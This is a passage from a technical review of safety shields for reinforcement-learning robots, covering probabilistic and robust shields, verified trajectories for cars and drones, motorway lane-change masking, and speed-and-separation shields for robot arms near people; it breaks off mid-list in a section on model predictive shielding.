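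Ideally, a shield would keep the risk of the whole run within a limit and never interfere with a policy that already does so. If the limit is zero, the shield from the safety game does both. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

The proof uses a fork in the road. A fair coin toss sends the robot left or right, each side has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash may not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side meets this limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes. When the robot reaches the left shortcut, the shield cannot determine whether the policy is safe, because that depends on what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the left shortcut, it may interfere with a safe policy. If it permits the left shortcut,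 it must block the right one, and then it interferes with the safe policy that takes only the right shortcut.

The researchers' practical solution is a shield that adapts to the actions the robot tries to take. At first, it permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds each action the robot tried to take to the permitted set if even the riskiest policy this would allow stays within the limit. At the fork, the first shortcut the robot tries becomes available in later episodes, and the other stays blocked. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee.

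In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit on risk, an agent that ignored safety had a 24.0% risk without a shield. A shield that let each action exceed the lowest risk by a fixed margin never intervened, leaving this risk unchanged. The classical shield reduced the risk to zero but permitted only 20.7% of the agent's choices. The adaptive shield permitted 53.8% of them, with a risk of 16.0%. It needs data to permit more choices, and all these shields need a complete model with exact probabilities.

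*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dilemma at the fork by making the learner declare how it will divide its risk among possible outcomes. The learner starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk. At each step, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed its current one. Before the coin toss, it could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages to 50%. The shield can then permit the left shortcut and must block the right one. The impossibility proof doesn't cover this method because it assumes that the shield has access only to the history and the current choice.

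### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the model. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes. This keeps the shield from blocking actions to guard against events the model rules out, but after such an event the shield permits everything. If the forklift moved two cells in one step, the robot would lose its protection from then on. An emergency stop would probably be a better response. The guarantees also fail if the camera mistakes the forklift for a shelf, even when the model of movement is correct.

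Alshiekh and colleagues reply that there is no way to know which actions are safe without some model, and in their experiments they found that building one was worth the effort. Pranger and Könighofer are more cautious, calling modelling a formidable challenge that requires expertise many practitioners lack. Their software generates models automatically, but only for its own grid worlds.

Another option is to learn the model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) belongs to a line of work that, according to Heck and colleagues, learns an approximate safety model while the policy trains. A shield built from such a model can offer a formal guarantee only if the model's accuracy is also guaranteed.

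Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct a shield for cases where the probabilities are uncertain. They sample each action in each state many times and calculate an interval that contains the true probability of each outcome with high confidence. The shield is then computed using the worst values within these intervals. For a single outcome at 95% confidence, the crash probability could still be as high as 31% after ten trials without a crash, but only 0.37% after 1,000. A real shield needs wider intervals because all of them must be correct at once.

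They compared this with a shield that used only the best estimate of each probability, in six environments that included versions of *Pac-Man*. With small and moderate samples, the simpler shield often failed to reach the required level of safety, though it frequently earned high rewards. The robust shield met the requirement but earned less until it had more data. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. Each safety estimate came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than these figures.

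The method also needs a safe source of samples. The researchers used a simulator to try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Doing this on a physical robot would involve the same unsafe exploration that the shield should prevent.

### When the shield blocks too much

A shield can also keep the robot from discovering good behaviour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in which a drone delivered a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. A shield that allowed no risk made it fly a long way round a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With these two shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or with none, although lower risk limits led to fewer violations.

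Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the robot stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. This can free a robot that is stuck because the shield is too cautious, but it also weakens protection if the robot is stuck because its surroundings are dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, but their argument requires the shield's behaviour to stay fixed, so it does not cover a shield whose δ changes. Even with a fixed shield, the learner finds the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

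### Too many states

Each feature added to a model multiplies its number of states. Tracking whether each of 30 packages has been collected, for example, multiplies the number by about a billion. The shield's model can ignore packages because they don't affect collisions. By leaving out such details, Jansen and colleagues reduced one *Pac-Man* model from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They then calculated the risks separately for each decision, looking only ten steps ahead, which left many models of about a million states each. The calculations for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

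They also calculated the risk from each opponent separately and combined the results. This saves a lot of time but can underestimate the danger. A robot in a corridor could escape one forklift approaching from either end, but not two approaching from both ends at once.

Accounting for momentum adds more states to the shield's model, because position alone does not distinguish a parked car from a speeding one. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends the safety game to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which are calculated from successive positions. If a car is at positions 10, 7 and 5 in successive steps, its velocities are −3 and −2, and its acceleration is 1. A limit on acceleration therefore involves three positions, and a limit on jerk four. Such limits could help with machines like the tendon-driven neck that was damaged by rapidly changing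 commands.

The obvious method treats every sequence of four positions as one state of the game. With 100 possible positions, this gives 100 million states. Cano and colleagues show that the shield only has to store the last three positions, because the fourth is the one the robot is about to enter. This reduces the number of states to a million, and they prove that a shorter memory is not enough in general. Another of their algorithms first discards every sequence that breaks the speed limit, then handles acceleration and jerk. Both algorithms substantially reduced the computation in their experiments.

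Even with these savings, many robots need models that are too large for this approach. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, while Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state individually and so works only for small models. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. If the model distinguishes only 100 values of each, it has 10²⁴ states.

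## Cars and drones that choose among verified trajectories

A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate add up to twelve dimensions, far too many for a shield that lists states one by one. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) checks whole movements instead, letting the learner choose only among short trajectories that end in a stop. Before training, RTS calculates the space the robot might pass through while following any of them.

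RTS builds on a planner called Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD). *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of RTD on two real robots. A Segway moving at up to 1.25 metres per second and a small car at 1.5 metres per second both drove safely among randomly placed boxes. RTD picks each trajectory by optimisation and looks only a few seconds ahead, so it relies on a separate route planner that engineers tune by hand. RTS replaces the route planner with a policy that learns from long-term reward.

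### A plan that contains its own stop

The learner for the RTS car picks a speed to reach after 2 seconds and a sideways shift to complete after 4 seconds. A formula turns these values and the car's current motion into a smooth 6-second path that ends with the car stopped, and a conventional controller steers the car along it. The learner picks again every 2 seconds, so the car normally drives only the first third of each plan. The drone's learner picks a velocity in each of three directions for a 3-second plan, which it can replace after 1 second.

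The calculation before training finds every position that the plans could pass through. It also estimates how far the real robot may stray from its plan and adds the size of the robot's body. The result is a reachable set that records which choice leads to which positions.

Suppose a cart is moving along a line at 2 metres per second, and an obstacle begins 3.5 metres ahead. The learner picks a speed k between 0 and 4 metres per second. The cart changes steadily to that speed over one second and brakes steadily to a stop over the next, so it travels 1 + k metres. Tracking error and half the cart's length add up to 0.3 metres in either direction. Across all choices of k, the stopped cart could occupy anywhere from 0.7 to 5.3 metres, which overlaps the obstacle. But for a given k, its front gets no further than 1.3 + k metres, so every speed up to 2.2 metres per second is safe.

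RTS stores these sets as zonotopes, which are sets of the form c + Gβ, where c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are directions, and each entry of β can be anything from −1 to 1. With k = 2 + 2β₁, the cart's final position is 3 + 2β₁ + 0.3β₂. The learner's choice fixes β₁, a step Shao and colleagues call slicing, while β₂ stays free because it represents the error and the cart's body. The computer then enlarges the obstacle by the remaining uncertainty, so that it begins at 3.2 metres, and tests whether the planned point lies inside it. This test takes only a few linear inequalities for each obstacle and time interval. The car's plan has 120 intervals of 0.05 seconds.

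If the learner's choice fails a test, RTS samples other choices, sorts them by distance from the original, and takes the first one that passes every test. If none passes, the robot continues its previous plan.

### Why a safe plan is always available

The robot starts at rest and clear of obstacles, so staying put is its first verified plan. At each later decision, it either switches to a new verified plan or continues the old one, which RTS has already checked through to a full stop. After stopping, it can remain still indefinitely because the obstacles don't move. By induction, the robot always has a verified plan to follow.

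If the cart chooses k = 2.2, it travels 2.1 metres in the first second. If no new plan passes or the computer doesn't finish in time, the cart brakes over another 1.1 metres, and its front stops no further than 3.5 metres from the start. The cart calculates its next plan while following the current one, starting from its predicted position at the switch, so a late plan delays it without making it unsafe.

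The theorem assumes that the tracking-error set contains every deviation that can occur. Shao and colleagues estimate this set by simulating the most extreme combinations of starting states and choices. They prove that an extreme choice gives the largest error for a simplified one-dimensional actuator. For the full robot, they assume that the largest actuator error produces the largest error in the robot's movement. This makes the estimate plausible but doesn't prove it for the twelve-dimensional drone model, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the dimension. The drone model also leaves out air drag and is valid only up to 5 metres per second. The hard guarantee therefore depends on an estimate that engineers would need to test on the real machine.

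### Why trajectories are cheaper to check than motor commands

If the learner set the car's acceleration and steering every 0.05 seconds, a 6-second movement would involve 240 numbers instead of two. The shield would also have to establish that each command leaves a safe continuation, which a trajectory ending in a stop already includes. The reachable sets account for the detailed physics before training, so only the slicing and the inequalities remain for each decision.

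Kousik and colleagues use a continuous family of trajectories, defined by a few adjustable numbers, to avoid the problems of two earlier approaches. Some earlier methods verified a fixed library of movements, which may contain nothing suitable for a cluttered room. Others let the planner choose any movement, and then needed large safety margins to cover the tracking error of every possible movement. However, a robot limited to the family can't use a safe manoeuvre outside it, even when that manoeuvre is the only way past an obstacle.

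### Results for the car and the drone

Shao and colleagues tested RTS in simulation. The car had to drive 500 metres along a road with obstacles, and the drone had to fly through a 100-metre tunnel with randomly placed boxes. They trained the car for 20,000 episodes and the drone for 2,000, then ran 500 tests of each. The baselines were an unshielded learner, a version of RTS with a limited list of choices, and two versions of RTD, one that maximised the learner's reward and one that followed a hand-tuned route planner.

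| Robot and method | Reached goal | Stopped safely | Collided | Mean planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, RTS | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.058 s |
| Car, RTS with listed choices | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% | 0.057 s |
| Car, no shield | 82.4% | 0% | 17.6% | 0.00002 s |
| Car, RTD with learner's reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 0.20 s |
| Car, RTD with route planner | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% | 0.17 s |
| Drone, RTS | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% | 0.22 s |
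| Drone, RTS with listed choices | 71.8% | 28.2% | 0% | 0.18 s |
| Drone, no shield | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00001 s |
| Drone, RTD with learner's reward | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0% | 0.86 s |
| Drone, RTD with route planner | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0% | 0.22 s |

With RTS, the car also had no collisions during training, whereas the unshielded car collided in 40.2% of its training episodes. Mean planning times were well below the limits of 2 seconds for the car and 1 second for the drone.

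The unshielded drone is a weak baseline because it learned to crash quickly. A crash ended its stream of negative rewards, and the reward penalised being near obstacles but not the collision itself. RTD with a route planner is a better comparison. RTS reached the goal more often than RTD on both tasks, but RTD earned slightly more reward on average on the drone task.

With RTS, the shield intervened in 3.3% of the car's decisions and 90.6% of the drone's. The car had mostly learned to propose safe plans, while the drone's success depended heavily on the shield's corrections.

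In a third task, a cart had to swing up a pendulum without leaving a short track. RTS succeeded in 99.6% of tests and always kept the cart on the track. The unshielded learner succeeded in 98.2% and let the cart leave the track in 1.4%. RTD with the learner's reward never succeeded, because it kept moving the cart back and forth for a small immediate reward.

### Finding the nearest safe action

Random sampling can miss a safe choice, especially when the learner sets many numbers at once. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) instead uses optimisation to find the safe action closest to the learner's choice. The method can also work directly with a robot's nonlinear equations of motion, without a simplified planning model.

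To do this, they use polynomial zonotopes, which can represent products and powers of the learner's variables. Suppose a robot drives for one second at a speed of 2 + α₁ metres per second and an angle of 0.2α₂ radians from straight ahead, where α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1. It moves sideways by about 0.4α₂ + 0.2α₁α₂ metres. An ordinary zonotope can't represent the product α₁α₂, so it replaces that term with an unknown error of up to 0.2 metres, and even driving straight ahead seems to risk a sideways drift. A polynomial zonotope keeps the product and correctly gives no drift when α₂ is zero.

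The safe choices may form several separate regions, for example to the left and right of an obstacle. The optimisation therefore needs yes-or-no variables for which side to pass, which can make it slow to solve. Replacing the curved sets with ordinary zonotopes speeds up the calculation but rules out some safe actions.

The team compared their shield with RTS by running the same trained drone policy in 100 new tunnels. Both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 decisions. The average correction was 1.13 metres per second with projection, about 7% smaller than the 1.22 with RTS. Smaller corrections might help the drone finish more often, but this test measured only their size.

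In another test, a simulated drone had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area. Only the learner trained with the shield avoided all violations during training. It converged after 400,000 steps. A learner with a penalty took 2 million steps to converge and still entered the forbidden area afterwards.

The researchers also tested the shield on a real model racing car with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. They set the error bounds from recordings of the car. The unshielded policy hit an obstacle, while the shielded one avoided it and reached the goal. The optimisation took 0.14 seconds on average, so the method can run on a small onboard computer. The test is limited evidence of safety because it covered only one slow car on one course.

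*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, a 2026 case study on drone flight control, also uses zonotopes, but it requires a linear approximation of the drone's motion. Ordinary zonotopes are quick to calculate with, but the guarantee holds for the real drone only if the approximation error fits within the disturbance bound.

### What other traffic changes

Ending a trajectory with a stop is safe only if nothing drives into the robot, so on a road, a shield has to predict where other vehicles might be. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), Krasowski, Wang and Althoff calculate each vehicle's predicted occupancy, which is every place it could reach within its physical limits and the traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards on a motorway.

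The predicted occupancies grow quickly with time. After 0.4 seconds, a car braking at 11.5 m/s² is 0.92 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed, and after 2 seconds it is 23 metres behind. In dense traffic, the predicted occupancies can fill most of the road, and the researchers found that their learner drove more cautiously than normal drivers. Assuming tighter limits on how other cars move would leave more room, but the guarantee would fail if a real car exceeded them.

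They define safe behaviour as not causing a collision, similar to the rule that a ground robot must not be to blame for one. Their count therefore excludes collisions the learner did not cause, such as another car hitting it from behind. A stricter definition would make most driving impossible to verify. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a poorly specified safety rule may permit a car at a city intersection to do nothing but stand still.

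### Masking lane changes

The learner in the 2020 study chooses whether to change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right or stay in its lane. For each option, a planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The shield masks an option unless at least one of its trajectories avoids all predicted occupancies and ends in a state from which the car can remain safe. If no option passes, a verified cruise controller takes over and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

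For a following car at speed v_f and a leading car at speed v_l, this distance is

(v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f · t,

where a is the maximum braking of both cars, 11.5 m/s², and t is a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. If both drive at 30 metres per second, the required gap is only 9.6 metres. If the following car could brake at only 8 m/s², it would need 26.7 metres, so the guarantee depends heavily on the assumed brakes.

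The team used recordings of German motorway traffic, removing one vehicle at a time and giving its task to the learner. They tested two kinds of neural network. The shielded learners caused no collisions in training or testing, while the unshielded ones collided in 0.8% and 1.3% of test scenarios. The shielded learners reached the goal in 75.4% and 87.5% of scenarios, compared with 97.1% and 95.0% for the unshielded ones. Some of this gap may arise because recorded cars never make room for a merging vehicle.

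Shielded learners needed 1 million training steps instead of 3 million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, so training took about 16 times as long. When the team removed the shield after training, these learners collided in 23% and 27% of test scenarios because they had never encountered the dangerous situations the shield prevented.

### Steering and braking in traffic

Kochdumper and colleagues tested their projection method on 2,000 traffic scenarios in which the learner controlled acceleration and steering. The car collided in ten scenarios without the method and in none with it, and the share of scenarios in which it reached the goal rose from 95.35% to 96.25%.

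However, this shield looked only 0.8 seconds ahead. Even braking at 11.5 m/s², a car can stop in that time only from 33 kilometres per hour or less. A faster car could pass every check and still enter a state where a collision is inevitable. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly requires every safe state to be recoverable, a condition this shield lacks. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring each plan to end in a safe stop, as RTS does.

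In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff require every 2-second plan to end in an invariably safe set, a set of states from which the car can stay safe as long as other road users obey traffic law. The car must therefore keep enough distance to brake behind the vehicle ahead and, after a lane change, enough distance from the vehicle behind. The shield finds the safe trajectory closest to the learner's choice, planning speed first and then steering.

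They compared their predictions with the simpler assumption that cars ahead stay in their lanes and brake as hard as possible. In one example, both predictions were adequate for 0.4 seconds, but by 1 second the simpler one had missed a lane change. A shield based on the simpler assumption caused more unsafe outcomes as the planning horizon grew, while theirs caused none. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the other shield was designed to look only one step ahead.

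In training on motorway recordings, the shielded learner never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned faster than the unshielded one. These results exclude 16.5% of the original 2,816 scenarios, in which the shield found no safe plan at the start. Many of these cases probably arose because the original drivers violated the safe distance, as Krasowski and colleagues found in such recordings. In a preliminary test with random actions, 11.5% of all scenarios ended in collisions caused by other vehicles, which the definition of safety doesn't cover. This figure can't be used to predict the crash rate in real traffic, because the recorded vehicles couldn't react to the learner.

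The shield also took too long to compute, averaging 473 milliseconds when the car was supposed to replan every 400. A simulation can pause until the shield finishes, but a real car would have to continue its previous plan. Wang and Althoff expect faster code to reduce the delay.

If another driver breaks the law, there may be no safe trajectory left. The self-driving car follows the rest of its previous plan, then brakes or accelerates as hard as it can, with no guarantee of safety. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a policy to steer around obstacles in emergencies without losing control of the car or leaving the road. It uses a learned estimate of the safe states as a cost function during training, which discourages dangerous manoeuvres, but no shield blocks them.

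## A robot arm that learns beside a person

The shields for cars could assume that other drivers obey traffic law, but a person at a workbench may reach in any direction at any moment. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a shield for a six-joint robot arm mounted on the table where the person works. The shield stops the arm before the person could touch it, and checks 250 times a second that the arm can still stop in time.

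### Slow decisions, fast checks

Every 200 milliseconds, the learner chooses a new target angle for each joint, up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) from its current angle. A joint's top speed is 2 radians per second, so it can turn at most 0.4 radians in that time, and the learner normally replaces a target before the arm comes to rest there. Five decisions a second are enough to find a way around a person but far too few to react to a sudden movement. The shield therefore runs separately and checks every 4 milliseconds, or 50 times per decision.

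A planner first turns the targets into an intended trajectory. While the arm carries out one 4-millisecond step, the shield prepares the next:

1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended trajectory and adds a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
2. It calculates the space the arm would pass through during this combined movement, and the space the person could reach before the arm has stopped.
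3. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm follows the fail-safe trajectory that the shield verified in the previous cycle.

A failed check does not always bring the arm to a full stop. The shield checks again 4 milliseconds later, and if the person has moved away, the arm speeds up again. The proof is the usual induction, starting from an arm at rest. Braking along the same path also reduces computation, because the planner only has to change the arm's speed along a path it has already calculated.

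The overlap test uses capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. Some capsules enclose the movement of the robot's links, and others enclose everywhere the person's limbs could be. Two capsules overlap when the distance between their centre lines is no greater than the sum of their radii. Suppose a link's capsule has a radius of 0.1 metres and a forearm's has 0.05 metres. If the forearm could move 0.4 metres before the arm stops, the radius of its capsule grows to 0.45 metres, and the movement passes only if the centre lines are more than 0.55 metres apart. A check takes 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

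RTS, the shield for cars and drones, verifies a whole action before the robot begins it. For this arm, it would have to check 200 milliseconds of movement and then a stop of about the same length, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second could travel 0.8 metres. A shield that commits the arm to only 4 more milliseconds of movement before it stops has to allow for about 0.41 metres of hand travel, so the arm can work much closer to people. However, the arm may have to abandon an action partway through.

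### How far a person can move before the arm stops

The guarantee assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second and that a sensor, such as a motion-capture system, measures the person's position to within a known error. It also assumes that the arm follows its commands exactly, though designers can relax this assumption by enlarging the arm's capsules.

A joint that turns at 2 radians per second and brakes at 10 rad/s² takes about 0.2 seconds to stop, and a person can move 0.4 metres in that time. If the robot's gripper is 1 metre from the joint, it moves at 2 metres per second and travels another 0.2 metres while braking. When the gripper and the person are heading straight for each other, the arm must therefore start braking while they are at least 0.6 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement error.

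If the brakes are half as strong, the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, both distances double, and the required gap grows to 1.2 metres. If the arm instead moves twice as fast with the original brakes, it also takes 0.4 seconds to stop. The person's distance doubles but the arm's quadruples, so the required gap is 1.6 metres. The volume that must stay clear around each hand grows faster than the gap, because doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight.

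The fail-safe trajectory therefore brakes as hard as the manufacturer allows. At the gentler limit for normal movements, 2 rad/s², the arm would take a full second to stop, and a person could move 2 metres in that time. A sensor delay of 50 milliseconds would add another 10 centimetres.

The 2 metres per second figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far safeguards such as light curtains must be from dangerous machinery. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the 2024 edition still uses 2 metres per second for the upper limbs and 1.6 for walking. But according to the standard's scope, as published by Austrian Standards, it excludes running, jumping and falling, and other approaches can be faster. If a person trips, or their hand slips off a wrench, they might exceed the limit, and then the proof no longer applies.

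It is hard to prove that a robot will avoid moving obstacles without assuming some limit on how they move. In *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, Kiemel (2024) also replaced a learner's risky actions with braking, which strictly prevented collisions with fixed obstacles and between parts of the robot. For moving obstacles, Kiemel used risk estimates learned from data, which made collisions less frequent but did not rule them out.

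### Training beside a recorded person

Thumm and Althoff tested their shield in simulation. For the person, they used a motion-capture recording of somebody walking up to the table and using a wrench. In each episode, they shifted the recording by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and delayed its start by up to a second. The arm had 100 decisions, or 20 seconds, to bring every joint to a goal angle, and it lost a point for each decision until it succeeded.

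An untrained arm rarely reaches its goal, so this reward gives it little to learn from. The researchers therefore used hindsight experience replay, a method that treats positions the arm happened to reach as if they were its goals. Training lasted 6,000 episodes.

The first test used random goals. The unshielded arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes, but the shielded arm never hit the person while it was moving. Both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes by the end, and the unshielded arm got there slightly sooner.

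In the second test, the shortest path from the start to the goal led through the person. The unshielded learner collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% later, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded learner had no dangerous collisions and learned to move around the person.

This difference probably arose because a collision ended the episode, so the unshielded learner rarely found out what lay beyond the person. The shielded arm stopped and the episode continued, so it could learn that waiting or taking a detour leads to the goal. According to the paper's abstract, the shield significantly improves learning, but only the second test supports this.

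The reward may also have made the unshielded learner perform worse. The learner lost a point for every decision, so a collision stopped the losses, as it did for the RTS drone that learned to crash quickly. Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty for collisions and rates of 50 and 250 decisions a second, but none of these changes helped.

### What the guarantee means for the person

About 10% of the shielded learner's episodes with random goals ended with the person walking into the stopped arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the goal. The guarantee allows contact with a stopped arm because it rules out only collisions in which the arm is moving, a condition called passive safety that some ground robots also have to satisfy. The 10% probably overstates the problem, since the person's movements were recorded and a real person would usually walk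 around the arm. But walking into a stopped arm could still injure someone if the arm is holding something sharp.

The criterion comes from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, where it is called speed and separation monitoring. Thumm and Althoff worked from a 2021 draft of the first part, which covers the robot itself. The final version (ISO, 2025) replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025, and speed and separation monitoring is still in clause 5.10.3. The second part covers complete installations, and its new edition (ISO, 2025) has a mandatory annex on the separation distance.

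Thumm and Althoff describe their result as "ISO-verified human safety". This fairly describes the criterion, but the proof alone would not make an installation compliant. The new edition of the ISO standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only validate a whole application, including its tool, workpiece and program. It also sets requirements for the reliability of safety functions and the detection of faults, which a proof about trajectories doesn't address. The standard applies only to industrial workplaces that the public can't enter, so it wouldn't cover a learning arm in somebody's kitchen.

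### Allowing slow contact

*Human-Robot Gym* (2023) is a collection of simulated training tasks with this kind of shield built in. An arm that must stop before any contact can't hand anybody a cup, so the collection includes a mode in which the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before it touches a person.

That is very slow, and Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, worked out how much faster the arm could safely move. Their SARA shield limits the arm's kinetic energy on contact. The limit depends on the part of the body, the shape of the tool, and whether the arm could trap the person against a table or between two of its links. For an edged tool and a hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if the arm could trap it. With an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value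 in one of the team's tests, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second (from E = ½mv²).

SARA shield uses the lower limit unless it can rule out trapping, for example because the gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the hand, or because the arm is moving away from the table.

To measure the benefit, the team recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and solving a puzzle. They then simulated how much of a pick-and-place movement the arm would complete, compared with an arm without a shield.

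| Method | Share of movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Stop as late as possible before contact (the 2022 criterion) | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, always assuming the arm could trap the person | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The last three figures are for a blunt tool. On a real arm, stopping before contact allowed 55.9% of the movement, and SARA shield allowed 93.7%. The arm followed a fixed route in all these tests, so they measure how much a shield slows the work but not how it affects learning. The team also had the arm strike a force sensor 100 times, covering four tool shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit.

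The extra speed depends on more favourable assumptions. SARA shield assumes no part of the body approaches at more than 1.6 metres per second, whereas ISO 13855 uses 2 metres per second for hands within half a metre. It also assumes the person doesn't make the impact worse by moving into the arm. The 2022 shield doesn't need the second assumption, because its arm has already stopped when contact occurs.

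### Fewer sudden stops

Frequent hard braking is unpleasant for people nearby and strains the robot. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an intervention occurs could reduce it, but the right size is hard to find. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried this on a simulated navigation task in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while with a penalty of 0.1 the learner put avoiding interventions above everything else and performed far worse.

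Their alternative is to check the learner's whole action, followed by a stop, before the robot begins it. If the check fails, the software corrects the action in one of two ways. Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes. Proactive projection looks for the longest obstacle-free part of the straight line towards the intended position. Neither method always finds a suitable action, but this doesn't endanger anybody because the fast shield keeps running.

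In a simulated reaching task beside a person, the fast shield alone intervened in 2.5% of decisions, or about ten times in a full episode of 400. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%, replacement with no loss of performance and projection with a slight loss. A constrained learner, which had to keep the number of interventions below a limit, did not learn the task well. In the navigation tasks, projection again greatly reduced interventions, but replacement was less effective because it often failed to find a safe action.

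Stopping isn't always safe. One of these navigation tasks has buttons that can become forbidden at the moment the robot touches them, so a robot that stops on one may be violating a constraint. The researchers therefore had to leave the buttons out of their shield.

They also ran the trained policies on a real arm, where both methods let it move away from the person and made its movements smoother. The evidence for this is a video demonstration, not a measured comparison.

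### Moving a shield to a different arm

Engineers normally have to adapt a shield to each new arm. With *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), they only have to supply a standard description file of the arm, the positions of nearby objects, and a simulator that can check whether a set of joint angles causes a collision.

X-Safe treats each posture of the arm as a point whose coordinates are the joint angles. It draws 1,024 random points near the current posture and tests them for collisions. If too many collide, it uses flat boundaries to cut off the regions that contain them and draws new points, up to 12 times. The result is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, that is probably almost free of collisions. If the polytope doesn't cover the arm's full range in the direction of the chosen action, X-Safe keeps the direction and shortens the movement. This form of action masking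 slows the arm as it approaches an obstacle.

The guarantee is that if the polytope passes a statistical test, at most 2% of its volume leads to collisions, with 99.5% confidence. Beaudin and colleagues treat this as a 2% limit on the risk of each step, which is correct only if the policy's actions are spread evenly over the polytope. A policy that reaches between objects might favour the dangerous edges, although X-Safe tests extra points around the planned movement to reduce this problem. A 2% risk per step would also allow about 21 steps with a collision in an episode of 1,057 steps, the average length in their main test.

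The measured rate was much lower. In that test, a simulated Franka Panda arm had to find a can in a cluttered bin and move it to another bin. Without protection, the arm was in collision in 31.3% of steps. With X-Safe, the rate was 0.04% according to the paper's results table and 0.02% according to its text. The success rate fell from 73.3% without protection to 66.4% with X-Safe. RAIL, an earlier shield based on reachable sets, had a success rate of 53.2%.

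Part of this advantage comes from X-Safe's fallback. When no polytope passes the test in time, X-Safe moves the arm towards the middle of the latest polytope, away from obstacles. When the team made the arm stop instead, success dropped to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

The team then used X-Safe on a real arm from a different maker, a UFactory xArm7. They changed the maximum size of a joint movement and added a safety margin, so that the arm also moved towards the middle of the polytope when an action came very close to its boundary. They put an obstacle in the arm's usual path. The arm collided in all 25 runs without X-Safe and in none of the 25 runs with it. The success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. With only 25 runs, the true risk of a collision with X-Safe could still be as high as 11% per run, at 95% confidence.

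X-Safe can't yet replace the 2022 shield for an arm working beside a person. It assumes that objects stay still or move only occasionally, and it checks the arm's positions without calculating how long the arm takes to stop. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles such as people to future work. Their policies had learned from demonstrations, and they added X-Safe only after training, so the experiments did not test it on a robot that was still exploring.

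## Checking each action against a way back: model predictive shielding

A car or a robot arm can make itself safe by braking, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a cart that balances a pole has to keep moving to hold the pole up. Such robots need a backup controller that does more than brake, and working out in advance every state from which it would succeed can take too much computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids that computation by simulating the backup controller at every step, starting from the state the learner's action would lead to.

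### The check and its proof

The shield needs a model of the robot, a backup controller, a safe region and a time limit of N steps. Whenever the learner picks an action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates the learner's action for one step.
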